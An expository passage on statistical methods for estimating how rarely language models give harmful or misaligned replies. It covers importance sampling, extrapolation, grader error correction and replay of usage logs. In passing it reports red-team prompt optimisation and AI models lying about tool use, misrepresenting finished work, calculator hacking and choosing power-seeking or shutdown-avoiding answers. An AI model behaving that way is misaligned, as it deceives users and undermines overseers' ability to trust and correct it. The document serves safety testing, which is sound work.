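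Unlike splitting, this program always keeps some replies from each group, so a refusal that turns harmful halfway through still counts. The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, even at random. But the 500 promising copies descend from only 10 replies, and another 1,000 starts might easily have produced 7 or 13, which alone adds an error of about 30%.

Good grouping therefore matters for precision. A grader that reads only the first few words of a reply usually can't tell how the reply will end. Liu and colleagues therefore sorted early fragments by the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing, and later fragments by the grader's score.

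They tested the method on a very small model that writes children's stories. Given one particular opening, the model produces a toxic story about 12 times in a million. Each method used 14,336 samples per run. The table shows how much each method's estimates varied from run to run. The variation for plain sampling was calculated from the known rate.

| Method | Standard deviation, per million |
|---|---|
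| Plain sampling | 29 |
| Altered-model sampling, as Angell and colleagues do it | 37 |
| Weighted ensemble, best variant | 20 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by grader score only | 48 |

The best variant needs about half as many samples as plain sampling, a modest gain for such a rare failure. The altered model did worse than plain sampling on this task, which shows how much that method depends on a good proposal. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the average of their best variants' estimates came within 1% to 4% of the reference. Such small differences are probably luck, because that average has a standard error of about 25% and the reference is based on about 13 toxic stories.

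They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests with 1,024 samples. For one request in the illegal-goods category, a plain sample of 10,000 had 2.5 harmful replies per 1,000. The weighted ensemble estimated 3.1 per 1,000, and the altered-model method estimated 5.7. In two other categories, 3% to 4% of replies were harmful, and plain sampling would have been about as precise as either method.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. In the story task, the researchers lowered the score at which a story counts as toxic, which made toxic stories about six times as common, and recalculated the rate from the samples they already had. The weighted ensemble's estimates were off by 1% to 14%, while estimates from altered models were off by about 60%. A proposal tuned to the old failures rarely produces the new ones, the same gap in coverage that makes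 an estimated crash rate precise but wrong. Developers rewrite their graders' instructions, so reusable samples could save them a lot of work.

A third approach extrapolates from models that fail more often, without sampling the rare event itself. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe variant in different proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rises. Suppose the blends comply 40% of the time with a 50% share of the original, 8% with a 60% share, and 1.6% with a 70% share. Each step divides the rate by five, so three more steps give about 1 in 8,000 for the original model. If the rate fell only fourfold at each of those last three steps, the true rate would be about twice as high.

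Pernice and Aranguri tested a 4-billion-parameter model on requests that it had refused 100 times in a row. They checked how well each method separates requests the model answers at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answers. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it beat importance sampling. This tests ranking, so a method could do well even if its estimated rates were all ten times too high. Their importance sampling also drew every reply from the less safe variant, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to stabilize the weights.

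### Small changes in wording

All of these methods estimate $Q$ for one prompt, but $Q$ can differ widely between prompts that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of failure was 1.3 in 10 million for one request about spreading xenophobia and 28% for the most dangerous rewording of it. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produce harmful replies.

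If wording matters this much, then $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$ is large and real failures are closer to the bottom rows of the first table than to the top row. A tester who knows $Q$ precisely for a few hundred benchmark requests still knows little about the average of $Q$ over everything users type, so she has to sample rare prompts as well as rare replies.

### Rare prompts, in very small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the opposite extreme, where all the randomness is in the prompt. Their models always write the most likely next token, so $Q$ is either 0 or 1. They estimated how often a model would write a particular next token that it almost never writes, given inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and the models had only one, two or four layers.

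One family of methods searches for inputs that trigger the target token and weights each by $p/q$. The tester can calculate $p$ because she defined the input distribution. The other family records the activations of many ordinary inputs just before the model chooses a token, and splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder. With 10,000 recorded inputs, this gives 100 million artificial activations, some of which would produce the target token even though no recorded input did. The first family, importance sampling over inputs, was the most accurate overall.

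*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens, which makes its estimate exactly zero. Recombining activations avoids zeros but tends to give estimates that are too high. It treats the two parts it recombines as independent, though extreme values can occur together in real activations.

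Zeros also cause trouble for anyone who compares methods. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat r$ of a true probability $r$ with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4 and one ten times too low costs 6.7, because an underestimate hides a real danger. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much. To get around this, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has those probabilities in practice. They propose a family of losses instead:

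$$\int_{r}^{\hat r} \frac{t - r}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty for a zero finite, and $\alpha$ sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this is Wu and Hilton's loss. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, overestimating and underestimating by a factor of ten give the same loss.

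Which method does better depends on how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. Parulekar and Liu's own estimator fits a distribution to recorded activations and runs multilevel splitting on it, so it rarely returns zero. When the loss penalized errors in both directions about equally, this estimator beat the recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, recombination often did better because it erred upwards. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method that errs upwards may be the better choice for auditing catastrophic risks.

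Splitting also depends on the fitted distribution of activations, just as a simulated crash rate depends on its traffic model, so its estimates are guaranteed to be right on average only to the extent that the fit is good. All of this work concerns a single token from a tiny model, which is far from estimating how often a commercial chatbot gives a harmful answer.

### Why a red team's prompt has no weight

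Wu and Hilton note that red-teaming yields a probability only if the tester can compute the sampling ratios, and for real traffic she usually can't compute the numerator or the denominator. The denominator $q$ is easy to compute if a language model wrote the prompt in one attempt, but if an attacker revised the prompt until the model failed, $q$ is as unknown as it is for a crash that an optimiser found.

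The numerator, the chance that an ordinary user would send exactly this text, is harder to estimate. A message of several sentences is almost always unique, so it won't appear in the logs however often people ask that kind of question. A developer could train a language model on users' messages and use its probabilities as $p$, but small errors multiply along the text. If the model overstated the probability of each token in a 30-token message by 20%, the weight would be 237 times too high.

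Without the weight, the tester still knows something. If a prompt makes up a known share of traffic and the model fails on it with a known chance, the natural rate is at least the product of the two. A lower bound on $Q$ is therefore useful, and there are practical ways to get one. If a proposal $q$ generates only failing replies, the chance of failure is the average of the weights, and an average is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean:

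$$\ln Q(c) = \ln E_q[w(x)] \ \ge\ E_q[\ln w(x)]$$

Suppose half of the sampled failures have a weight of 1 in 10,000 and the other half 1 in a million. The true chance is about 50 per million, but the lower bound is only 10 per million. When a few weights are huge, though, the bound varies much less from sample to sample than the plain average does.

In June 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce published its own lower bound, the propensity bound. According to the lab's description on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it bounds how often, and how strongly, a model's replies meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train programs that write realistic prompts to bring out the behaviour in models with public weights, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The prompts are meant to sound like something a user might say, which makes the failures more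 relevant than those from strings of nonsense characters. But a natural-sounding prompt may still be one that almost nobody sends, so a lower bound of 10% on that prompt doesn't imply any particular minimum failure rate in ordinary use.

### From the worst prompts seen to the worst to come

A tester can also extrapolate from prompts that rarely fail to the larger number of prompts she can't test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, does this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use, for example, to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

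They first measure $Q$ for each prompt in a small test set. Let $T(n)$ be the failure chance that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they assume that

$$-\ln T(n) = C\,n^{-b},$$

and they fit the constants $C$ and $b$ to the ten highest values of $Q$ in the test set. Suppose one prompt in 100 fails more than once in a million tries, and one in 1,000 fails more than once in 10,000 tries. The quantity $-\ln T$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If each tenfold increase in prompts cuts it by another third, then the worst prompt in 10,000 fails about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. No single prompt in the test set looked alarming, but in the larger set one would fail about once in 60 tries.

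For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly defined failure as the model writing one particular harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate directly. This understates the chance of a harmful answer, since the model could word one in other ways.

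The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. If the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method forecast too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one, so it erred on the cautious side more often. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a tell-tale keyword as a failure, the average error for the worst prompt was a factor of about 1.5. Those failures were common enough to show up within a few hundred replies per prompt.

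The worst prompt matters for deciding whether an attacker can succeed, but it isn't the natural rate. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ replies fails, which they call aggregate risk:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - Q(c_i)\big)$$

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure in $n$ prompts. When it is small, it is about $n$ times the natural rate, so either can be calculated from the other. With test sets of 1,000 prompts, the typical forecast of aggregate risk was wrong by a factor of about 20.

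They also tried a less hostile setting, using 100,000 standing instructions that companies might give a model, such as to act as a health assistant. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of how often an instruction would lead the model to choose the bad answer were off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

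In these experiments, Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because they needed the true answer to check their estimates against. Going from a thousand prompts to a billion would extend the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale, and only ten points would determine its slope. The researchers also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. They suggest that developers could draw test prompts from past usage or a small trial release.

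Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their rewordings. If a share $F(\tau)$ of tested prompts has a failure chance of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts has a failure chance above $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. They measured $F$ on 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and predicted the results for the rest well. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts, and the new prompts were unusually similar to the ones used to measure $F$.

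### Reading more of the suspicious conversations

A tester can still use importance sampling over prompts if she weights groups of conversations instead of single texts. She can count the share of logged messages that a filter flags, even though she can't say how likely a user is to send a particular message. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of stratified sampling for rare failures, in which the tester oversamples the conversations most likely to go wrong and then corrects for the oversampling, but they report no results from it.

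Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million. A filter flags 0.1% of logged conversations, and these contain 80% of the failures. The tester draws 50,000 prefixes from the flagged part and 50,000 from the rest, generates one reply to each and has a grader read them all. If $W_h$ is the share of traffic in part $h$, and $K_h$ of the $n_h$ replies fail, her estimate is

$$\hat r = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{K_h}{n_h}.$$

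In the flagged part, about 8 replies in 10,000 fail, so she finds about 40 failures. They add $0.001 \times 40/50{,}000$, or 0.8 per million, to her estimate of the natural rate, and this figure is accurate to within about 30%. In the unflagged part, only about 2 replies in 10 million fail, so she almost certainly finds none. By the rule of three, 50,000 replies without a failure show only that fewer than 60 per million fail there. She can be confident that the natural rate is at least about 0.55 per million, but her upper limit is about 61 per million, about 60 times the true rate.

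Dividing the same 100,000 replies differently shows the trade-off.

| Replies from the flagged part | Replies from the rest | Expected failures found | Upper limit for the rest, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (a plain random sample) | 99,900 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 5,000 | 95,000 | 4 | 32 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 40 | 60 |

A plain random sample gives a tighter upper limit than the even split, but it would probably contain no failures to learn from. The sample in the middle row gives nearly as tight a limit as the random sample and contains about four failures. To show that fewer than one in a million unflagged replies fail, the tester would need to check 3 million of them and find no failures, however many flagged replies she checked.

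A better filter doesn't lower the limit by itself. If the filter caught 99% of failures instead of 80%, the tester would find about 50 failures in the flagged part, but her 50,000 clean replies from the rest would still be consistent with up to 60 failures per million. To use the filter's quality in the estimate, she would have to know what share of failures it catches. She could test it on failures that a red team found, but those may be easier to spot than the ones ordinary users run into.

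The grader's mistakes also change the estimate much more in the unflagged part than in the flagged part. If the grader wrongly marks one harmless reply in 10,000 as a failure, it produces about five false alarms in each part. Each false alarm adds only 0.02 per million to the estimate in the flagged part but 20 per million in the unflagged part, where five would raise the estimate from about 1 per million to about 100. A person should therefore reread every failure the grader reports, which is feasible when there are about 50.

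The filter also has to flag conversations before the new model has written anything. It uses the user's message and the old model's reply, so it is good at finding conversations like those in which earlier models failed. But a new kind of failure, such as the calculator hacking that first appeared with GPT-5.1, can happen in conversations that the old model handled well. Most cases of it would then be among the unflagged conversations, which the tester samples at the lowest rate.

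Within the flagged part, the tester can combine this approach with the methods for rare replies. If each flagged prompt fails only once in 1,000 tries, she could estimate $Q$ for each prompt with an altered model or a weighted ensemble, then average the estimates. According to the second row of the first table, this could cut the number of prompts she needs by a factor of about 1,000 when the failures are spread evenly over the flagged prompts. It doesn't help with the unflagged part unless she can run the same methods on a large random sample of ordinary prompts. Angell and colleagues say that testing their own method on realistic everyday prompts would be a valuable next step.

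## What breaks when logs are missing or unlike future use?

A sample of logs gives the natural rate of failures only if people keep using the model as they did when the developer collected the logs. Their requests change over time, partly because the model itself changes. An agent's failures also depend on files and websites that its log records only in part. Outside the large developers, most people who want to test a model have no logs at all.

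### The same model in a different week

OpenAI's failure rates typically vary more from week to week than from one model to the next, but Williams and colleagues found that above the 75th percentile, variation was greater between adjacent releases than within one. Fresh logs reduce the effect of weekly drift. The largest changes, however, come mostly with a new model, and replaying old prompts can reveal them only if those prompts trigger the failures involved.

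Some of the drift depends on the day of the week. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If a failure happened only in personal conversations, it would be about 40% more common on a Saturday than on a Tuesday, with no change to the model. That difference matters because it is nearly as large as the typical error in OpenAI's forecasts, a factor of 1.5.

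On April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Suppose tax normally makes up 1% of use, and the model makes a serious error in 100 of every 100,000 replies about tax and in 10 of every 100,000 replies about anything else. The overall rate is then 10.9 per 100,000 on a normal day and 17.2 when tax rises to 8% of use just before the deadline. A forecast for April based only on February's logs would miss the rise.

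Use also changes gradually over months. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, report that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of use in data ending in July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that from April to September 2024, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, while requests to write a text rose from 6% to 12%. A failure that happens only when the model writes a text would have become nearly twice as frequent in those six months.

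A developer who knows the new mix can correct for it without running the model again. If $r_k$ is the failure rate on requests of type $k$, and $p_{\text{new}}(k)$ is that type's share of the new use, then

$$r_{\text{new}} = \sum_k p_{\text{new}}(k)\,r_k.$$

This is importance sampling with the old log as the proposal distribution. Each old request of type $k$ gets the weight $p_{\text{new}}(k)/p_{\text{old}}(k)$. For the tax deadline, the developer could use the previous April's share of tax requests and the failure rates from her own replays. The correction assumes that requests within a type haven't changed, which is more plausible for narrow types. But each narrow type contains fewer logged requests, so its estimated failure rate is noisier.

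### Requests that no old log contains

The weight is useless if the old share is zero, which can happen when a model gains a new ability. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests to make, analyse or find images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. Logs from before the release contain some such requests, but presumably few of the sort the new tool attracted.

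Suppose image requests make up 0.1% of an old log and will make up 5% of use after a release. A replay of 100,000 logged requests includes 100 of them, and each counts 50 times to match the new share. If none of the 100 replies is a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate for image requests. Image requests alone could then add up to 150 failures per 100,000 replies, more than the total for most of the categories OpenAI tracks. OpenAI's replay also leaves out conversations with attached files, so it can't estimate failures in a growing use that depends on them.

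Williams and colleagues warn that their results hold for the modest shifts between GPT-5 releases and don't cover a large jump in what a model can do. New kinds of use also spread the logs across more tasks. Anthropic (2026) found in the March edition of its index that the ten most common tasks made up a smaller share of chat use in February 2026 than in November 2025. To cover a new ability, a developer can write test requests and guess what share of use such requests will make up, then replace the guess with a count once a small group of users has had the model for a few weeks.

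### People who respond to the model

So far the exposure model has been something that exists before the test and stays put. But people choose what to ask partly by what the model does, so the exposure depends on the model too. If $Q_M(c)$ is the chance that model $M$ fails on request $c$, its natural rate is

$$r(M) = \sum_c p_M(c)\,Q_M(c).$$

Replaying the old model's logs puts the old model's $p$ next to the new model's $Q$.

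Ordinary users may change little over time. Hicke and Tomlinson tracked about 12,000 Copilot users from what was probably their first conversation. Over a user's history, messages became 6% to 10% more complex, while the changes in the whole population over the same months were about three times as large. The population changed because people who joined later used Copilot differently from earlier users. If the same is true elsewhere, old logs are a fair guide to a developer's existing users, but she still has to guess how new users will behave.

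*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that participants took a steadily wider range of topics to the chatbot, with a marked rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o. They also used it more for sensitive subjects such as mental health. Copilot users, by contrast, narrowed their range by 10% to 30%. The difference may be because Copilot was part of a search engine, but if so, neither group's behavior reliably predicts how people will use a third product.

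OpenAI's replays put an upper limit on how much this can have mattered in one release. Changes in people's requests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, whatever their cause, made no forecast wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

Drivers change their behaviour around automated cars by a similar amount. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings from Waymo's cars, which track every vehicle around them, to compare 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the others, and the difference remained when they compared only cut-ins at similar speeds.

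| Gap when the other car cut in | Share of cut-ins in front of a Waymo car | Share of cut-ins in front of a human-driven car | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% | 0.63 |
| 5 to 10 metres | 58.9% | 37.4% | 1.57 |
| 10 metres or more | 32.0% | 48.2% | 0.66 |

A tester who fitted her exposure model to human drivers could correct her importance weights by multiplying them by the ratios in the last column. Her corrected crash rate would be 37% lower if all the crashes came from gaps under 5 metres, and 57% higher if they all came from gaps of 5 to 10 metres. The ratios don't measure whether people cut in more often per mile, which could change the rate further. Alhuraish and colleagues found that in 91% of the cut-ins in front of a Waymo car, the other car was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap wasn't closing at that moment.

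The direction of the effect can vary with the vehicle. In the simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), the share of following time that drivers spent at short gaps fell from 28.5% to 18.1% when there were more automated trucks on the road. The paper says this result needs confirming on real roads, because observations of ordinary traffic show an opposite pattern for light trucks.

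Attackers could shift the exposure by far more than a factor of two, because they look for requests that work and then repeat them. Suppose one user finds a prompt that makes a new model fail half the time. If the prompt makes up 1 in 100 million messages, it adds 0.005 failures per million messages. If it then spreads through a forum and makes up 1 in 100,000 messages, it adds 5 failures per million, a thousand times as many, even though the model hasn't changed.

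Replaying old logs would probably not reveal attacks that work only on the new model, because nobody had a reason to keep sending prompts that failed on the old one. The logs contain the attacks that worked on the old model, and the developer may have since fixed the weaknesses they exploited. The new model then looks safer on replay than it will be once attackers have found its weaknesses.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues share this limitation because their simulated attackers don't adapt. The researchers note that even data from a small trial release wouldn't capture changes over time. To catch such changes, a developer can rerun her estimate every week after release. A prompt that spreads on a forum will then appear in her sample within days if it has become common enough to matter.

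### Agents and the world they act on

Choosing an exposure unit is hard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, for example to edit files and run commands. Anthropic's June report found that people who write a blog post with Claude in its chat products typically go back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, its tool for programmers, a typical session that produces a blog post has one human message. If the model made the same serious mistake once in 1,000 blog posts in both, the rate per human message would be 1 in 13,000 in chat and 1 in 1,000 in Claude Code. A rate per finished task avoids this difference, but an agent's task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the tester has to replay all of them.

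Replay is difficult because the files and websites each call depends on may have changed since. If the tester instead lets the model act on the real systems, the model could leak data or delete something during the test, which is the kind of harm she is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues let a second language model play the part of the tools. When the new model runs a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the command would have produced. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, its coding agent, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

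- the original session, so that it can repeat the real result when the new model makes the same call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a sealed environment where it can actually run commands
- a searchable database of real tool calls and their responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would pick the simulated ending half the time. It did so in 11.6% of cases without the extra help and in 49.5% with all four kinds. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the result doesn't merely reflect a weak, unchanging judge. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, its rates of misbehaviour were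 close to the real ones. The researchers also give forecasts for GPT-5.5 in internal use, but no real rates to compare them with.

A simulator whose endings beat real ones in 49.5% of a judge's comparisons can still miss the rare events that matter. Suppose one real ending in 100 contains an unexpected tool error, and the model misbehaves after one such error in 1,000 and at no other time. Its real rate of misbehavior is 1 in 100,000, but a simulator that never produced those errors would give a rate of zero. If the judge spotted the difference every time a real error appeared and guessed in all the other pairs, the simulated ending would still win 49.5% of the time. Access to the original session reduces this danger, since the simulator can copy the errors that really occurred, but it helps less when the new model takes different actions from the old one.

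The sessions also came from employees of one company and included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. Customers' agents may work with systems that nobody can copy, such as a bank's live records.

### When most of the flags are false

Even with perfect logs, the grader's false alarms can outnumber the real failures. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000. A million replies would then contain about 10 real failures and 100 false alarms, so the measured rate would be about 11 times too high.

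Statisticians have had a correction for this since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen worked it out for imperfect medical tests, and several papers from 2026 apply it to model graders. Let $s$ be the share of real failures that the grader flags and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the share $a$ of all replies that it flags, which is $a = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$. Solving for the true rate gives

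$$r = \frac{a - f}{s - f}.$$

In the example, $a$ is 11 per 100,000, $f$ is 10 per 100,000 and $s$ is 1, so the formula gives 1 per 100,000. The tester has to know $f$ very precisely because she is subtracting two nearly equal numbers. If people check 200,000 harmless replies, they will find about 20 false alarms, give or take 9, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from below zero to about 5 per 100,000. To estimate $f$ with a standard error of 10% of its value, they would have to check a million replies, which would leave little need for the grader.

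*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses the same problem for rule-breaking posts. When the true rate is 0.1%, a grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items overstates the rate by 90%. The paper also explains that a convenient set of labelled examples can give the wrong $s$ and $f$, because graders make more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others and a sampling method that favours risky items changes the mix of content. The remedy is to draw the items for human checking with the same method as the main sample and weight them the same way.

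A newer family of corrections, prediction-powered inference, starts from a small set of replies that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes one version as

$$\hat r = \bar y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat a_{\text{test}} - \hat a_{\text{cal}}),$$

where $\bar y_{\text{cal}}$ is the failure rate that people found in the labelled set, $\hat a_{\text{cal}}$ and $\hat a_{\text{test}}$ are the grader's flag rates on the labelled set and on the full sample, and $\lambda$ is a number chosen to reduce the noise. This works well for common failures. But a random set of 1,000 labelled replies has about a 90% chance of containing neither a real failure nor a false alarm in the example. Both labelled terms are then zero, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula returns the uncorrected 11 per 100,000.

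The two corrections also differ in whether a tester can reuse her labels for a new model. She can reuse $s$ and $f$ if the grader makes the same mistakes on the new model's replies as on the old one's. This saves labelling, but the new model may fail in ways that the grader has not been tested on. Prediction-powered inference requires new labels each time, because the labelled replies must come from the model she is measuring.

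For rare failures, it is usually better to have people reread every flagged reply, which in the example means 110 out of a million. This leaves the failures that the grader missed, and rereading a random sample of unflagged replies won't find them. Finding no failures in a sample of 3,000 would show only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged replies are failures, and that limit is a hundred times the true rate.

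A grader can miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader that checks agents handling transactions over several turns, and found that it caught about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. On one dataset it flagged nothing. The correction formula can't recover the true rate in that case, since $a = 0$ gives a rate of zero or less for any value of $s$. If a grader that catches about a fifth of failures flagged 10% of turns, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on its false alarms. The study treats that range as a rough illustration, because catching a fifth of the patterns doesn't mean catching a fifth of the individual failing turns.

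### Public conversations instead of private logs

Government institutes and university researchers can't replay OpenAI's logs. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, had three GPT-5 models generate a new final reply in each, and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private logs. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 would mean an estimate of about 24 or 4.

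That is a small loss for prompts two or three years old. But WildChat was much less reliable for comparing models. Predictions based on it about which of two models would fail more often in a given category were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. And 100,000 conversations are too few to reveal failures much rarer than 3 in 100,000.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. WildChat prompts also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the people who wrote those prompts had been talking to models that didn't do this. So old prompts can reveal a new failure if the failure doesn't require a new kind of request.

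Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, than for the other two. That figure can't be a plain ratio of average error factors. The average factor over all eight categories of misaligned behaviour was 3.6, so the average for the six can't exceed 4.5. Their statistical test for rare events also showed significantly larger errors for the six, so the estimates were clearly worse there, though it's unclear by how much. They measured real rates in ChatGPT, where few conversations involve long tasks with tools. The gap would probably be wider for a coding agent.

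Outsiders also can't read a model's private chain of thought, which some of OpenAI's graders use. Hiding it raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for one category, in which a model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

Researchers can also use WildChat prompts to rank models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and a GPT-5.4 grader looked for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also appeared in an audit with Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging difficult conversations, the two methods gave the same order for 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the grader, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

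WildChat differs from ordinary use in known ways. Hicke and Tomlinson compared Bing Copilot with a larger edition of WildChat, which has 4.8 million conversations, and found that even people who rarely used WildChat resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Among occasional users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while travel made up 0.6% and 3.2%. Much of the later material in the larger edition comes from programs that send thousands of requests using the same template. About two thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used had two user messages or fewer, and in 3% the user only said hello.

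A tester could correct the mix of topics with the same weights as for changing use. A travel conversation would count as about five conversations, and a creative one as about a sixth of one. The weights would not correct differences within each topic, such as the absence of requests to agents. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, holds a million conversations from a site where visitors tried out chatbots in 2023, so it is just as old and probably includes even more people testing the model instead of using it.

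### Usage statistics and models that nobody logs

Developers publish aggregate figures instead of conversations. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives each topic's monthly share of ChatGPT use from July 2024 to September 2026. It covers individual accounts but not company accounts or Codex, and OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Anthropic's index covers chat, programming sessions and requests from other companies' software.

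Such figures can supply $p(k)$ for broad types, and an outsider can measure $r_k$ by writing test prompts for each type. But dangerous requests are a tiny part of a broad type. "Practical guidance" is one of the most common topics in ChatGPT, and its published share doesn't show how many people ask for guidance on making a poison. A developer could add that number to its statistics without releasing any conversations, though publishing it might also tell attackers how many other people make such requests.

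Because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, even its developer lacks the logs. The best view of how these models are used comes from companies that host many models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to hundreds of models. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Role-playing was far more popular than accounts that focus on office work would suggest.

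The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and an investment firm, never saw the text of the requests. OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on at most the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of the requests and gave the researchers only the category. The data don't include people who run a model on their own computers. They can retrain the model before using it, and then it is no longer the system that the tester measured. Shares of tokens also differ from shares of requests, because a single programming session can use as many tokens as hundreds of short questions.

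### What a tester can report without an exposure model

A tester who doesn't know how often each type of request occurs in real use can still publish the failure rate for each type, along with the prompts she used. The failure rate for requests about extremism, for example, depends on the tester's mix of phrasings as well as on the model, as the reworded requests to Llama 3.1 8B showed.

If she can say roughly how common each type might be, she can turn the rates into a range. In this made-up example, the limit for a very serious failure is 1 per million replies.

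| Type of request | Failure rate in tests | Plausible share of use | Failures per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for dangerous instructions | 2% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 to 2 |
| Fiction that calls for the same instructions | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 1 |
| Everything else | None in 3 million replies to public prompts | Nearly all | 0 to 1 |

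The total is between 0.03 and 4 per million, so she can't tell whether the model meets the limit. The table shows that a count of direct requests would help most. If the developer counted them and found 1 in 200,000, the first row would shrink to 0.1 and the upper end of the total to 2.1. The third row depends on the public prompts resembling the rest of real use, which the tester can't check.

She can also avoid guessing the share, and instead calculate how large it would have to be for the model to break the limit. If $L$ is the limit and $r_k$ the failure rate for one type, the share has to stay below

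$$p^*_k = \frac{L}{r_k}.$$

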